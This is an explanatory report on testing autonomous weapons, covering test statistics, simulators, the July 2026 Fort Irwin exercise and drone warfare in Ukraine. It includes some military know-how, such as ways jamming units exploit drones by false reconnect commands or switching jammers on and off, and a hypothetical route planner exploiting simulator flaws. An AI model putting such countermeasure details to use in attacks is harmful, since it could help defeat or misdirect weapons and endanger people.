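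A designed experiment reduces the number of flights needed by changing several factors at once according to a plan. For eight factors with three settings each, a standard plan has 27 flights. Nine are in daylight, nine at dusk and nine at night, and every pair of settings from different factors, such as dusk and snow, occurs exactly three times. Testers can compare the nine dusk flights fairly with the nine daylight ones because each setting of the other factors appears equally often in both groups. The same 27 flights allow similar comparisons for the other seven factors. If testers instead changed one factor at a time from a fixed baseline, with nine flights at the baseline and nine for each change, they would need 153 flights.

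These plans work best when testers measure a quantity, such as the distance at which the munition recognises a tank, because recording only a hit or miss gives less information. Even then, 27 flights may be too few to detect a small difference, so testers calculate in advance how likely the plan is to detect a difference of a given size. The test office, DOT&E, has taught these methods for years. Its *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) contain a 2012 training course on designed experiments, a tutorial on this calculation and case studies from air warfare.

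Using only 27 flights works if the factors act more or less separately. If the munition misses tanks only when they are under nets in snow, testers may wrongly attribute the misses to another factor, perhaps jamming.

Combinatorial testing, which needed nine flights to cover every pair of settings in the earlier example, is meant only to trigger faults and doesn't estimate how much each factor matters. The test plan is a table called a covering array, with one row for each flight and one column for each factor. The US standards agency NIST publishes covering arrays for testers.

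For the munition, 15 flights are enough. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, cite a published result that 15 is the minimum for thirteen factors with three settings each, and deleting five columns from that array leaves one for eight factors. The minimum for eight factors can't be below 11, because five factors already need that many. Other published values that they cite give similar limits for covering every set of three:

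| What the flights must cover | Combinations of settings | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 252 | 11 to 15 |
| Every set of three | 1,512 | 33 to 45 |
| Every set of six | 20,412 | At least 729 |
| All eight factors together | 6,561 | 6,561 |

Mathematicians seldom know the exact minimum number of tests. Hiess and Kampel determined it for five cases, all with only two settings per factor, with the help of a computer search that ran for almost 512 days. This matters little to testers, because a couple of extra flights are few compared with the thousands saved.

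More importantly, the 15 flights leave many sets of three settings untested. Each flight contains 56 such sets, so together the flights cover at most 840 of the 1,512. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of failure reports in which combinations of at most four to six factors caused most software failures, depending on the application. If the munition's faults follow this pattern, covering every pair of settings will miss some of them, and covering every set of six would take at least 729 flights.

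Those analyses also concern software that fails every time a particular combination of inputs occurs, whereas the munition may fail on only some flights in the same conditions. The array also can't cover a factor that nobody listed, such as frost on the camera lens. Testers can't enter 15 clean flights into the formula and claim a reliability, because they chose the conditions for variety and not in proportion to the operational profile. To estimate reliability they need a sample of real conditions, even though a covering array is often better at finding faults.

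### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

For some uses, no practical number of trials can show that a system is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would average about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for one failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

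They then looked for ways around this. Projecting improvement from earlier failures didn't help. For six experimental programs, they calculated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target. Running tests faster than real time could help with a system that receives very few inputs. If software receives one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. But the munition's camera supplies new images continuously, and someone has to establish the right answer to every test.

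Another approach is to combine two or more systems that fail independently. Suppose the munition attacks only if its ordinary camera and its thermal camera both identify a tank, and each camera mistakes one harmless vehicle in a thousand for a tank. If their errors are independent, both cameras will make this mistake for only one harmless vehicle in a million, and testers could show this with a few thousand trials of each camera.

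However, they would first have to show that the errors are independent. Butler and Finelli found no way to do this without measuring how often both systems fail together, which takes as much testing as the original problem. There is also evidence against independence, at least for software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that both 1993 papers cite, 27 versions of the same program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being difficult for every version. A combine harvester with a hot engine and a long unloading pipe could look like a tank to both cameras.

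In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

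Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without one could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate. Testers of the munition could similarly count how often it briefly mistakes a tractor for a tank, which should happen more often than an attack on a tractor. But this helps only if they know how often such mistakes lead to attacks.

Weapon testing can still be useful, because few people would demand a failure rate of one in a billion from a loitering munition. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, since sophisticated technology also protects their users from the enemy. A test can realistically show a reliability of 0.90, and sometimes 0.99. But if the Army launched 10,000 munitions in a war, a rate of one wrongful attack per thousand flights would mean about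 ten wrongful attacks. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a wrongful attack.

Engineers still disagree about how much weight to give statistical tests of the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends such tests at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that they can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The British nuclear industry's guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, avoided the problem by never assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

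### Getting more from fewer flights

Bayesian statistics allows testers to count earlier evidence. They start by assigning a probability to each possible reliability, which together form the prior, and revise these probabilities after every flight. If they start by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 21 clean flights make them 90% sure that the reliability is above 0.90. If the munition has already made 40 clean flights in developmental testing, and the testers count each as a quarter of an operational flight, they need only 11 clean operational flights to be equally sure.

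The whole saving depends on giving the earlier flights a quarter weight, which is a judgement. At full weight, the 40 earlier flights would be enough on their own. If company pilots flew them in good weather without jamming, they may deserve almost no weight, and the testers would again need 21 trials. The law requires a separate operational test of major weapons regardless of the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that if testers know almost nothing about a program's reliability beforehand, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. If testers want even odds that it will last a million hours but can only run it for 1,000, they must essentially believe it will last that long before they start testing.

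A developer's good record doesn't justify that much confidence. If its last five products all met their reliability targets, the same kind of reasoning gives a six-in-seven probability that the next one will. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure this in software. A good record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect a dramatic improvement.

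Sequential tests save flights because testers use the early results to decide how long to continue. For example, testers could pass the munition if its first 26 flights all succeed. If exactly one fails, they would fly 16 more and pass the munition only if all 16 succeed. A munition with a true reliability just below 0.90 would pass less than 10% of the time. One with a true reliability of 0.99 would pass 94% of the time, compared with 80% in the 22-flight test, and would usually need only 26 flights.

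Testers have to write these rules before the first flight, because improvising them later makes the result misleading, as it did when the test was extended from 22 flights to 38. The munition also has to stay the same in both stages, so the developer can't fix the fault that caused the failure and then count the remaining 16 flights. No sequential plan can pass a munition at this standard in fewer than 22 flights, because even a perfect record has to satisfy the zero-failure formula. The method can also be used with computer models. A 2024 review by Anna Flowers and John Haman, listed in the Test Science Document Library for defence testers, covers designs that add simulated trials in small batches.

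Testing where failure is most likely can reduce the number of trials much further. Suppose the munition fails only in certain hard conditions, such as nets in snow, and these occur on 2% of missions. To keep the overall failure rate to one in a thousand, the munition can fail on at most 5% of flights in those conditions. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 59 flights in those conditions without a failure, instead of 2,995 drawn from the whole mission profile.

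Stress tests can measure reliability only if testers know where the munition is likely to fail and it almost never fails anywhere else. Those assumptions are often reasonable for a wing, which engineers can bend further than any flight will. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress is too high. A munition that recognises tanks through heavy smoke may still miss one in light smoke at dusk. They therefore see stress tests of software mainly as a way to find faults, not to measure reliability.

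The estimate that the hard conditions occur on 2% of missions also has to be right. If the enemy discovers the weakness and creates those conditions on 20% of missions, a munition that passed all 59 flights could still fail on one mission in every hundred.

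## Why can a weapon pass its tests and fail in the field?

A perfect score on a test range is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in combat if conditions there differ in ways that affect its performance. Engineers call it distribution shift when a system is used in conditions unlike those in which it was trained and tested. Suppose the loitering munition succeeds on 98% of flights over open ground and 60% over woodland. On a range where nine flights in ten are over open ground, its overall reliability is 94%. In a campaign where seven missions in ten are over woodland, its reliability drops to 71%, even though the weapon and its software are unchanged.

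Testers who know both rates can predict this drop. They can't predict the effect of a condition that was never tested, and test ranges leave out many. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, assessed the testing of 26 systems of all kinds and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The shortcomings it cited included ranges that couldn't support realistic trials, poor simulations, and test articles that differed from what the troops received. POGO has archived the report now that the Pentagon has removed its links to such reports.

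### The range and the battlefield

The simplest reason is that the weather in the field can differ from the weather at the test site. Some drone models tested elsewhere failed soon after they reached Hawaii, where the temperature was 100°F (38°C) and the air was full of salt water, according to a sergeant major quoted in Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*. The earlier tests may have been sound for the places where they were run. The test office often sees such gaps in advance. In 2025 it approved many test plans only with conditions, and one common complaint was that the plans covered too little of the operating environment, including the Arctic and the tropics.

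Clutter is harder to reproduce than heat. A test range is closed to the public, so the only tractors, buses and farm workers on it are the ones that testers bring. In the earlier example, where tanks made up one object in a hundred, most of the objects that the munition flagged were harmless. Testers can't see this on a range with one tank and three parked lorries. The munition could attack the tank on every test flight and still be dangerous over real farmland, where it would have many more chances to mistake a harmless object for a tank.

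### Situations too dangerous to stage

Safety rules remove some of the conditions that matter most from tests. Range officers clear people from the area and usually keep some way to end a flight, so nobody sees how the munition behaves when it dives towards a tank with villagers beside it. Testers can use dummies and an inert warhead, but this doesn't show how the munition responds to people running.

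The Navy has traditionally tested ships' close-in defences on an uncrewed vessel, the Self-Defense Test Ship, so that it can send a target at the ship without risking a crew. That vessel is near the end of its service life, and DOT&E warns that the Navy will need a replacement. Without one, testers would probably have to keep targets farther from crewed ships for safety, which would make the tests less demanding because a missile that passes to one side is easier for an automatic gun to handle than one that comes straight at it.

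Safety measures can also distort the score. Suppose the munition makes 25 flights, and a safety officer ends three early because the munition has turned towards the edge of the range. The other 22 succeed. If testers leave out the three aborted flights, they appear to have the 22 flights without a failure needed to show a reliability of 0.90 at 90% confidence. But the munition may have been about to fail on those three. Testers need to decide before testing starts how to count such flights.

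*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because a crash doesn't kill a pilot. This would help with trials where the main danger is losing the aircraft. It would help much less when the danger is the weapon choosing the wrong target, since the people at risk are then on the ground.

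### An enemy who follows the script

If the target tank drives the same loop on every flight, testers know where it was and can compare one flight with the next, and range officers know where the munition will dive. But the result may not hold for tanks that move differently.

Some of the Navy's targets have a similar limitation. The GQM-163 is a supersonic drone that simulates an anti-ship missile. According to DOT&E, it needs to fly farther and to copy the evasive manoeuvres and steep dives of some real missiles. If a ship's defences shoot down every GQM-163, they have beaten a target that is easier to stop than those missiles, and the test doesn't show how much easier. The Navy is looking for ways to improve the drone. It also needs a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine.

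The alternative is to let the enemy choose its own actions. At Fort Irwin, the Army's training centre in California's Mojave Desert, a resident regiment plays the enemy full time and tries to win. This finds weaknesses that a scripted trial would miss, but it makes the statistics worse. The designed experiment with 27 flights depends on dusk, snow and jamming occurring in planned combinations, and a commander who is trying to win won't wait until dusk just to complete the test plan. A sensible test programme therefore needs both scripted and unscripted trials.

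### Jamming and deception

Tests that treat the radio link as either working or dead may miss the effects of partial jamming. At Ivy Mass, an Army exercise that preceded the July 2026 trials at Fort Irwin, the opposing force had great success by merely degrading its opponents' systems, Breaking Defense reported. This is plausible because a unit that loses its radio completely will notice and change its plan, whereas one with a slow, patchy link may keep relying on it. The munition's operator might be looking at a picture on the tablet that is several seconds old.

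Test ranges can't yet produce all the interference a unit would meet in a major war. DOT&E asks for more emitters, and more kinds of them, to reproduce a realistic density of signals. It also wants movable full-size copies of enemy air-defence vehicles, with the right coatings and the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. A model that recognises a bare mock-up on a gravel pad may not recognise the same vehicle under branches.

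If an enemy jams the control link, a remotely piloted drone can no longer attack what its pilot chooses, but an autonomous munition may carry on and attack without anyone able to call it off. Testers therefore have to let the link fail and watch what the munition does next, which is awkward on a range whose safety rules depend on that link.

### Autonomous weapons acting on each other

Two munitions that each work alone may not work together. Both might choose the same tank, or each might treat the other's sudden dive as a threat and turn away. During a Pacific exercise called Project Kahuna, drones from several manufacturers, connected by software from the American defence company Anduril, at times had trouble coordinating. It isn't clear how much of the trouble came from the software's decisions and how much from the links between the drones.

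Small tests are poor at finding faults that arise when munitions interact. Suppose that any two munitions over the same square have a one-in-a-thousand chance per mission of setting off a fault in each other. Thirty test missions with two munitions each have only a 3% chance of producing the fault. Twenty munitions make 190 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, a single mission with twenty has a 17% chance of producing it. Tests with two munitions can't reveal faults that need three or more.

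Testing large groups of drones takes space, radio frequencies and instruments that can track every drone at once. DOT&E recommends that the Pentagon fund shared environments for testing several uncrewed systems together, which suggests that the existing ones are not enough. It also says that to test defensive ship-mounted lasers in the open air, the Navy will need realistic stand-ins for swarms of uncrewed aircraft and boats.

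### A cue from the training data

A model can get the right answer for the wrong reason, like the earlier one that associated tanks with sand. Pictures taken elsewhere would expose that mistake, but some false cues can also go undetected in a live trial. Suppose the munition's developer has a tank driven into place each morning, just before the photographer arrives, and the model learns to look for fresh track marks in the soil. It finds 95 of 100 tanks that have just moved, but only 40 of 100 that have stood still through a night of rain.

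The range crew also drives the tank into place shortly before each flight, leaving fresh track marks. A munition that relies on those marks would pass its flight tests but fail against an enemy tank that has been parked for some time. Testers can check for this by showing the model a tank without marks and marks without a tank, but only if someone has thought of the marks as a possible cue.

CNAS lists sensitivity to training data as one of the special difficulties of testing military AI. But there doesn't seem to be a public, documented case of a US weapon failing for this reason. The best-known story, about a neural network that was supposed to find tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones, is probably a legend. The fault may be rare in weapons, or developers and testers may not publish it.

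### What the test office has published on uncrewed systems

The test office, DOT&E, had little evidence to report in two of its annual report chapters on uncrewed aircraft. One, in the fiscal year 2024 report, covers a family of Army drones that launch from other aircraft and serve as decoys or find targets. The programme was too immature and had done too little operational testing for even a preliminary assessment. The Army did not intend these drones as lethal weapons.

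The other chapter, DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, covers an uncrewed, carrier-based Navy tanker that refuels other aircraft. The MQ-25 isn't a weapon either, but its history is a clear example of testing the wrong thing. The Navy had planned an operational assessment, including the first trials at sea, to inform the decision on starting production. After factory delays, the Navy proposed in December 2022 to rely on flights from 2019 to 2021 instead. Those flights used a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for.

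The test office rejected this evidence as inadequate. The prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system, communications and network design from the MQ-25 the Navy meant to buy, and Boeing flew it from a ground station the fleet will not use. Nobody had planned the flights as an operational assessment, and the test office hadn't observed them. The Navy received its first representative test aircraft in May 2025. The test office approved a new overall test plan that November, but it still had too little data to judge whether the MQ-25 was effective, suitable or survivable.

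When the Pentagon fields or tests a system early, its test office often has too little data to judge it fully. Ten of the 28 evaluations that the office published in fiscal year 2025 had this problem. The absence of a bad finding in the annual reports therefore doesn't show that a system works.

### The Fort Irwin exercise of July 2026

Trials with troops supply some of the missing evidence, though it is looser. The largest recent trial, Project Convergence Capstone 6, ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, as announced in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). More than 8,500 soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division used nearly 100 new technologies in a simulated war against the regiment based there. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) draws on four days at the exercise and dozens of interviews. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في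 الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* and Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ* summarise The Wall Street Journal's separate account.

Both accounts describe equipment problems in the desert. At around 43°C, servers and drones overheated and batteries wouldn't recharge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over hot hardware. Ridges cut off radio links, and enemy jammers disrupted the drones' video until soldiers flew the drones higher.

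Some drones did succeed. One platoon, down to a single armoured vehicle, used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles without giving away its own position. A water-cooled hybrid-electric drone worked day and night. Scouts who used a tripod-mounted antenna to extend the range of their Archer drones reported no crashes.

The exercise tested autonomy very little. The military required a human to take part in every AI-enabled decision involving Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets from the video and decided themselves what to strike. Some drones could follow a target automatically or fly home if they lost their link, and one operator could fly three drones through swarm software. But according to Minval Politika, the drones weren't fully autonomous and the AI wasn't helping their operators. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the equipment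 wasn't ready for the desert, but hardly any evidence about whether software can choose targets well.

It didn't test the drones' full range either. Anduril advertises more than 12 miles for the Bolt-M, but one soldier had flown it less than half that distance. Units shared the airspace and had short slots, so they chose many short flights over a few long ones. Soldiers also kept flights to half the maximum endurance or less, to save batteries and avoid losing drones. Even if all these flights had gone well, they would not have confirmed the makers' advertised figures.

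Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was speeding up changes to the Bolt-M's procedures, software and cooling. Teledyne FLIR, which makes the Rogue 1, disputed a soldier's complaint of a 30-second lag and up to ten minutes for assembly and packing away. A company spokesman called the lag "suspect" and wondered what had gone wrong with that user's set-up. The Army had kept the makers out of the training area, so they couldn't easily tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake.

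The Army should be able to settle some of these disputes, because its evaluators match soldiers' comments with digital records from the equipment. If a soldier reports that a program is slow, evaluators can check the logs for the reason. But the Army Test and Evaluation Command focused on the new command network rather than the drones, and it had no results to share when DefenseScoop asked. The exercise was an experiment, not an operational test of any one drone, so it did not determine whether the Bolt-M or the Rogue 1 is effective.

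### Which failures were failures of autonomy?

Reports that an "autonomous" weapon failed are often about a flat battery rather than an error by the model that identifies targets. A better battery can fix the first problem, but it won't stop a model from mistaking buses for tanks.

Trials in 2025 produced failures that could be of either kind. Stockman's *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* describes four days of tests in Alaska that June. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, paid manufacturers to launch prototype attack drones at targets while soldiers tried to stop them electronically. One drone searched the ground for a target it had been programmed to recognise, dived and landed about 80 feet away. Another dived into the ground at launch, and a third hit a mountain.

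TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* lists several failures. The most serious happened in May 2025, when more than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise off California and sailors warned of safety violations and a risk to life. Anduril has described such setbacks as a normal part of developing weapons. Trials are meant to find faults, so this is a fair point about prototypes, but it is a weaker defence for anything troops already depend on.

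Older exercises show the same mixture of causes. DroneXL (2026) describes an eight-day battle at Fort Irwin in which a unit launched only four drones instead of 42. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* covers an earlier exercise in the same series, in which one drone was supposed to guide a bomb that another had dropped.

| Failure | Reported cause | Was autonomy at fault? |
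|---|---|---|
| Bolt-M landed early, Fort Irwin, 2026 (Sky News Arabia) | Heat | No |
| Drones lost contact behind ridges, Fort Irwin, 2026 (DefenseScoop) | Terrain and radio links | No |
| Only four of 42 drones flew, Fort Irwin (DroneXL) | Batteries, power supply and radio interference | No |
| Guided bomb missed, earlier Project Convergence (C4ISRNET) | Lost network connection | No |
| Engine damage to Anduril's Fury jet, summer 2025 (TechCrunch) | Mechanical fault in a ground test | No |
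| Drone missed its target by 80 feet, Alaska, 2025 (Stockman) | Not given | Possibly: recognition, guidance or jamming could explain it |
| Drone boats failed off California, 2025 (TechCrunch) | Unclear | Possibly |

Five of the seven have an ordinary explanation, but that doesn't mean the autonomy worked. The four drones that did fly at Fort Irwin helped 18 soldiers account for nearly half of the mortar targeting, but a drone that overheats after a few minutes fails before its software can make a difficult choice. As engineers fix the batteries and radios, software faults should become easier to see.

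The two groups overlap. A lost radio link is a hardware problem, but what the weapon does without the link is a matter of autonomy. Similarly, if heat slows a chip, the model may process fewer frames per second and miss a tank that it would have detected on a cool day. To tell which kind of problem caused a failure such as the 80-foot miss in Alaska, testers need a record of what the camera recorded, what the model output and how the hardware was running at that moment.

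### Simulation as a remedy

Simulation can supply many of the conditions that a test range can't. Testers can add civilians and large numbers of enemy missiles, and repeat a scenario ten thousand times, without hurting anyone. In DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to the annual report for fiscal year 2024, the acting Director, Raymond O'Toole, wrote that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately test complex software and AI.

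Testers usually mix three kinds of trial. In a live trial, real people use real equipment. In a virtual one, real people use simulated equipment, as pilots do in a flight simulator. In a constructive one, a computer controls both the forces and their equipment. For example, a real aircraft can fly over the range while a data link adds simulated enemy radars to what its crew sees. The pilot fires a simulated missile, a model calculates its path, and the computer reports to everyone whether the target survived.

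Adding a simulated enemy to a crew's display is easier than adding one to the camera feed that a machine uses. For the munition, testers could connect the real chip to a computer that generates the images its camera would capture. The chip processes each image and sends a steering command, and the computer moves the simulated munition accordingly and generates the next image. This repeats until the munition dives or runs out of time. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. Testers can run thousands of flights overnight by running the same software on an ordinary computer instead, but they would miss any fault that comes from the chip. DOT&E recommends that the Pentagon invest in a synthetic range for autonomous systems that can run both kinds of test.

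### Checking the simulator

Simulated results are reliable only if the simulator is, so testers have to test the simulator too. They first verify that the program does what its designers intended. They then validate it by comparing its predictions with results from live tests. Finally, an official accredits it, which means accepting it for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because a simulator that is good enough to predict how far the munition can fly may be useless for predicting what it will recognise.

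Suppose the simulator predicts that the munition will recognise 80% of tanks under nets. Testers fly 20 live trials, and the munition recognises the tank in 11 of them. If the simulator were right, a result this poor would happen only about 1% of the time, so the testers should conclude that something is wrong. Perhaps the simulated nets are too thin.

Agreement is harder to interpret. If the munition recognises 16 of the 20 tanks, that matches the prediction exactly, but a munition with a true rate of 60% would also recognise at least 16 about one time in 20. A handful of live trials can therefore expose a bad simulator more easily than it can confirm a good one. The trials also check the simulator only under the conditions they cover, so they don't show that it is right about tanks under nets in snow. Testers need a simulator mainly for conditions they can't stage live, and they can't check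 its predictions for those conditions against live trials.

This work needs money and intelligence about the enemy, and both are in short supply. In fiscal year 2025, the test office rejected a test plan and an overall master plan because each had too few resources to check the simulations on which the assessment depended. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. According to DOT&E, America's main rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of those weapons.

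### The F-35 and its simulator

The F-35 fighter's operational test depended on a simulator. Open-air ranges couldn't present the aircraft with enough modern air defences at once, so the test plan included trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots fly simulated F-35s in real cockpits against dense simulated threats. The formal operational test began in December 2018, but the simulator wasn't ready, and pilots didn't complete the last trials in it until 2023.

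By law, the Pentagon could not approve full production of the F-35 until the test office had issued its report. In the meantime it kept buying the aircraft as low-rate production, and hundreds were in service by the time the report appeared in early 2024. The test office found serious shortcomings. The Pentagon approved full production a month after the report, nine years after the aircraft had entered service, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead*.

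O'Toole said the simulator made an adequate test possible because it offered dense threats that no range could. Testers and pilots can also reuse it for later versions of the F-35 and for other aircraft. But a test that ends after the Pentagon has bought hundreds of aircraft has little influence on whether it buys them. Waiting was better than accepting a simulator that nobody had checked, but the programme should have started building and checking the simulator much earlier.

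According to DOT&E, the simulator still needs more American and enemy aircraft, radio emitters and weapons, as well as advanced cyberattacks, before it can represent the first night of a war against a major power. A maker of cheap drones that revises its software every few weeks can't wait years for such a simulator. It needs one that is ready before the drone is and that testers can update as quickly as the maker updates the drone.

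### What nobody modelled

A simulator contains only what its designers put into it. If one reproduced the Bolt-M's flight, its camera, the enemy's tanks and the jamming, but not the temperature of the drone's electronics, the simulated drone would never overheat, at Fort Irwin or anywhere else. Running the simulation a million times would not reveal the problem, even with the wind, the light and the number of tanks varied at random, because temperature isn't one of the variables.

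Suppose the munition never fails in any condition the simulator includes, but 5% of real missions involve something it leaves out, and the munition fails on half of those. Its real failure rate is 2.5%. Yet by the formula in the previous section, a million simulated flights without a failure would appear to show that the rate is below about three in a million. More simulated flights would make the result look more certain without reducing the error, which comes entirely from the 5% of missions the simulator doesn't represent.

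Training the munition in the same simulator used to test it makes this worse. If its route planner learned by trial and error in a simulator that lets radio waves pass through hills, it may have learned to fly behind ridges, where the enemy can't see it. This would look like an excellent tactic when tested there, but in the desert the ridges would block the radio signal and the operator would lose contact.

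Designers can ask pilots, mechanics and weather specialists what they have left out, and they can add a margin for error, but they find many omissions only when someone flies the real weapon in harsh conditions. One such omission at Fort Irwin was presumably the fine dust that soldiers had to wipe off a drone's lens before take-off. Testers can measure how such dust affects the picture, add the effect to the simulator and try it with every target and every kind of light. This works only if some of the live flights take place in conditions the testers didn't choose, with instruments on board, and the testers investigate every result that the simulator failed to predict.

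## When does a test result stop being valid?

An operational test shows how one version of a weapon performed over a few weeks or months, in certain places and against a certain opponent. The result has no fixed expiry date, but even a very good test becomes weaker evidence as the weapon and its surroundings grow more different from those tested.

### What changes after a test

Some software updates replace a few lines of ordinary code, and engineers can usually trace what those lines affect. But retraining a model can adjust all its parameters at once. If the developer retrains the loitering munition to recognise tanks with metal cages, the munition may also treat tractors differently, and nobody can find that out by reading the code.

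A test result can stop being valid even if the weapon stays the same, because the conditions it is used in can change. The Army may test the munition in July and need it in February, or farmers may buy a new harvester that looks like a rocket launcher. Some Russian drones navigate by comparing their camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, according to Sergey Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president quoted in Fakti.bg's *Flash*. Radio jamming doesn't affect this method, but snow or shelling can make the ground look different from the photographs. Fakti.bg notes that the published information doesn't show how accurate the system is in cloud or over changed terrain.

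A test result can stop being valid when the enemy adapts. Unlike the weather, an enemy who discovers a munition's weakness will try to exploit it, and wreckage can help them find one. After a Russian drone struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators found that its computer wasn't encrypted and could see the stored terrain images and code that revealed what the drone had learned to attack, such as propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times).

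People in Zaporizhzhia now hang slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones won't recognise the tanks' shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian news report. It isn't clear whether the sheets work. If they do, earlier tests of how well the drone finds gas tanks no longer show how well it would find them in that city.

### How fast countermeasures appear in Ukraine

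Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko estimated that the cycle usually took a few months, but sometimes only a few weeks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports both estimates.

Individual changes can be faster. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (autumn 2026), an officer in charge of a jamming unit says his soldiers can overnight lose the ability to bring down a drone, after Russian engineers change its programming or hardware. For a time, his unit could make drones fall by sending a false command to reconnect to their operator. It also found that some drones turn back when they lose their signal and advance again when it returns, so soldiers could switch the jammer on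 and off until the drones ran out of fuel. A software update could remove either weakness.

Hardware is slower to change. Both sides' pilots have moved some video links to frequencies that the unit's equipment can't detect or jam. The officer once waited ten or eleven months for twelve pieces of equipment when he needed about 150. A test result for his jammers could therefore become outdated overnight, and the unit might need most of a year to get equipment that covers the new frequencies.

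There doesn't seem to be a reliable public count of how often makers update drone software in response. A commentary in Defense Daily says systems in Ukraine must receive updates within days, but that describes a need and isn't a measured average. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes Ukrainian systems that could go from prototype to the front within weeks.

Some weapons stay effective for longer, such as the drones Ukraine uses to intercept other drones. Sceptics expected Russia to make these interceptors useless within a month, an interviewee told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March, nearly two years after Ukraine began using them. Russia has tried several ways to protect its Shahed attack drones. The newest, a jammer on the back of the drone, has had mixed early results, according to a US analyst cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed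 drones*. A rule that every test result expires after three months would therefore be too strict for some results and too generous for others.

### How autonomous the drones were by late 2026

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns drones that steer themselves only at the end of a flight. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) describes a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, which found that AI-guided systems could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that fully autonomous "killer robots" weren't yet in use in Ukraine.

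Pilots still chose most targets in 2026. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that people flew the drones manually while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (29 October 2026) describes one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. In a test outside Kyiv, the pilot selected a moving car on a screen and let go of the controls, and the drone flew to it. Its computer can take over for the last 500 metres, so jamming the radio link at that point doesn't save the target. The drone is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, like the Javelin missile.

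Russia has probably gone further. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), CSIS judged that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Intercepted V2Us had no equipment for operator control but had enough computing power to recognise and choose targets. On 3 July 2026, DSnews.ua reported Beskrestnov's claim that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of another drone, the Molniya, in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia.

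The strike that exposed the unencrypted computer came three days later, when a Molniya hit a wall beside a petrol station and killed three people. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts cited by Kramer, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, but it chose what to hit there by itself, most likely propane tanks. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition depends partly on whether the target was the station or the tanks. The account comes largely from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its models.

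Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that the country had tested a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian troops have used Bumblebee drones, which can work with or without a pilot, according to a 7 October interview in LB.ua (2026).

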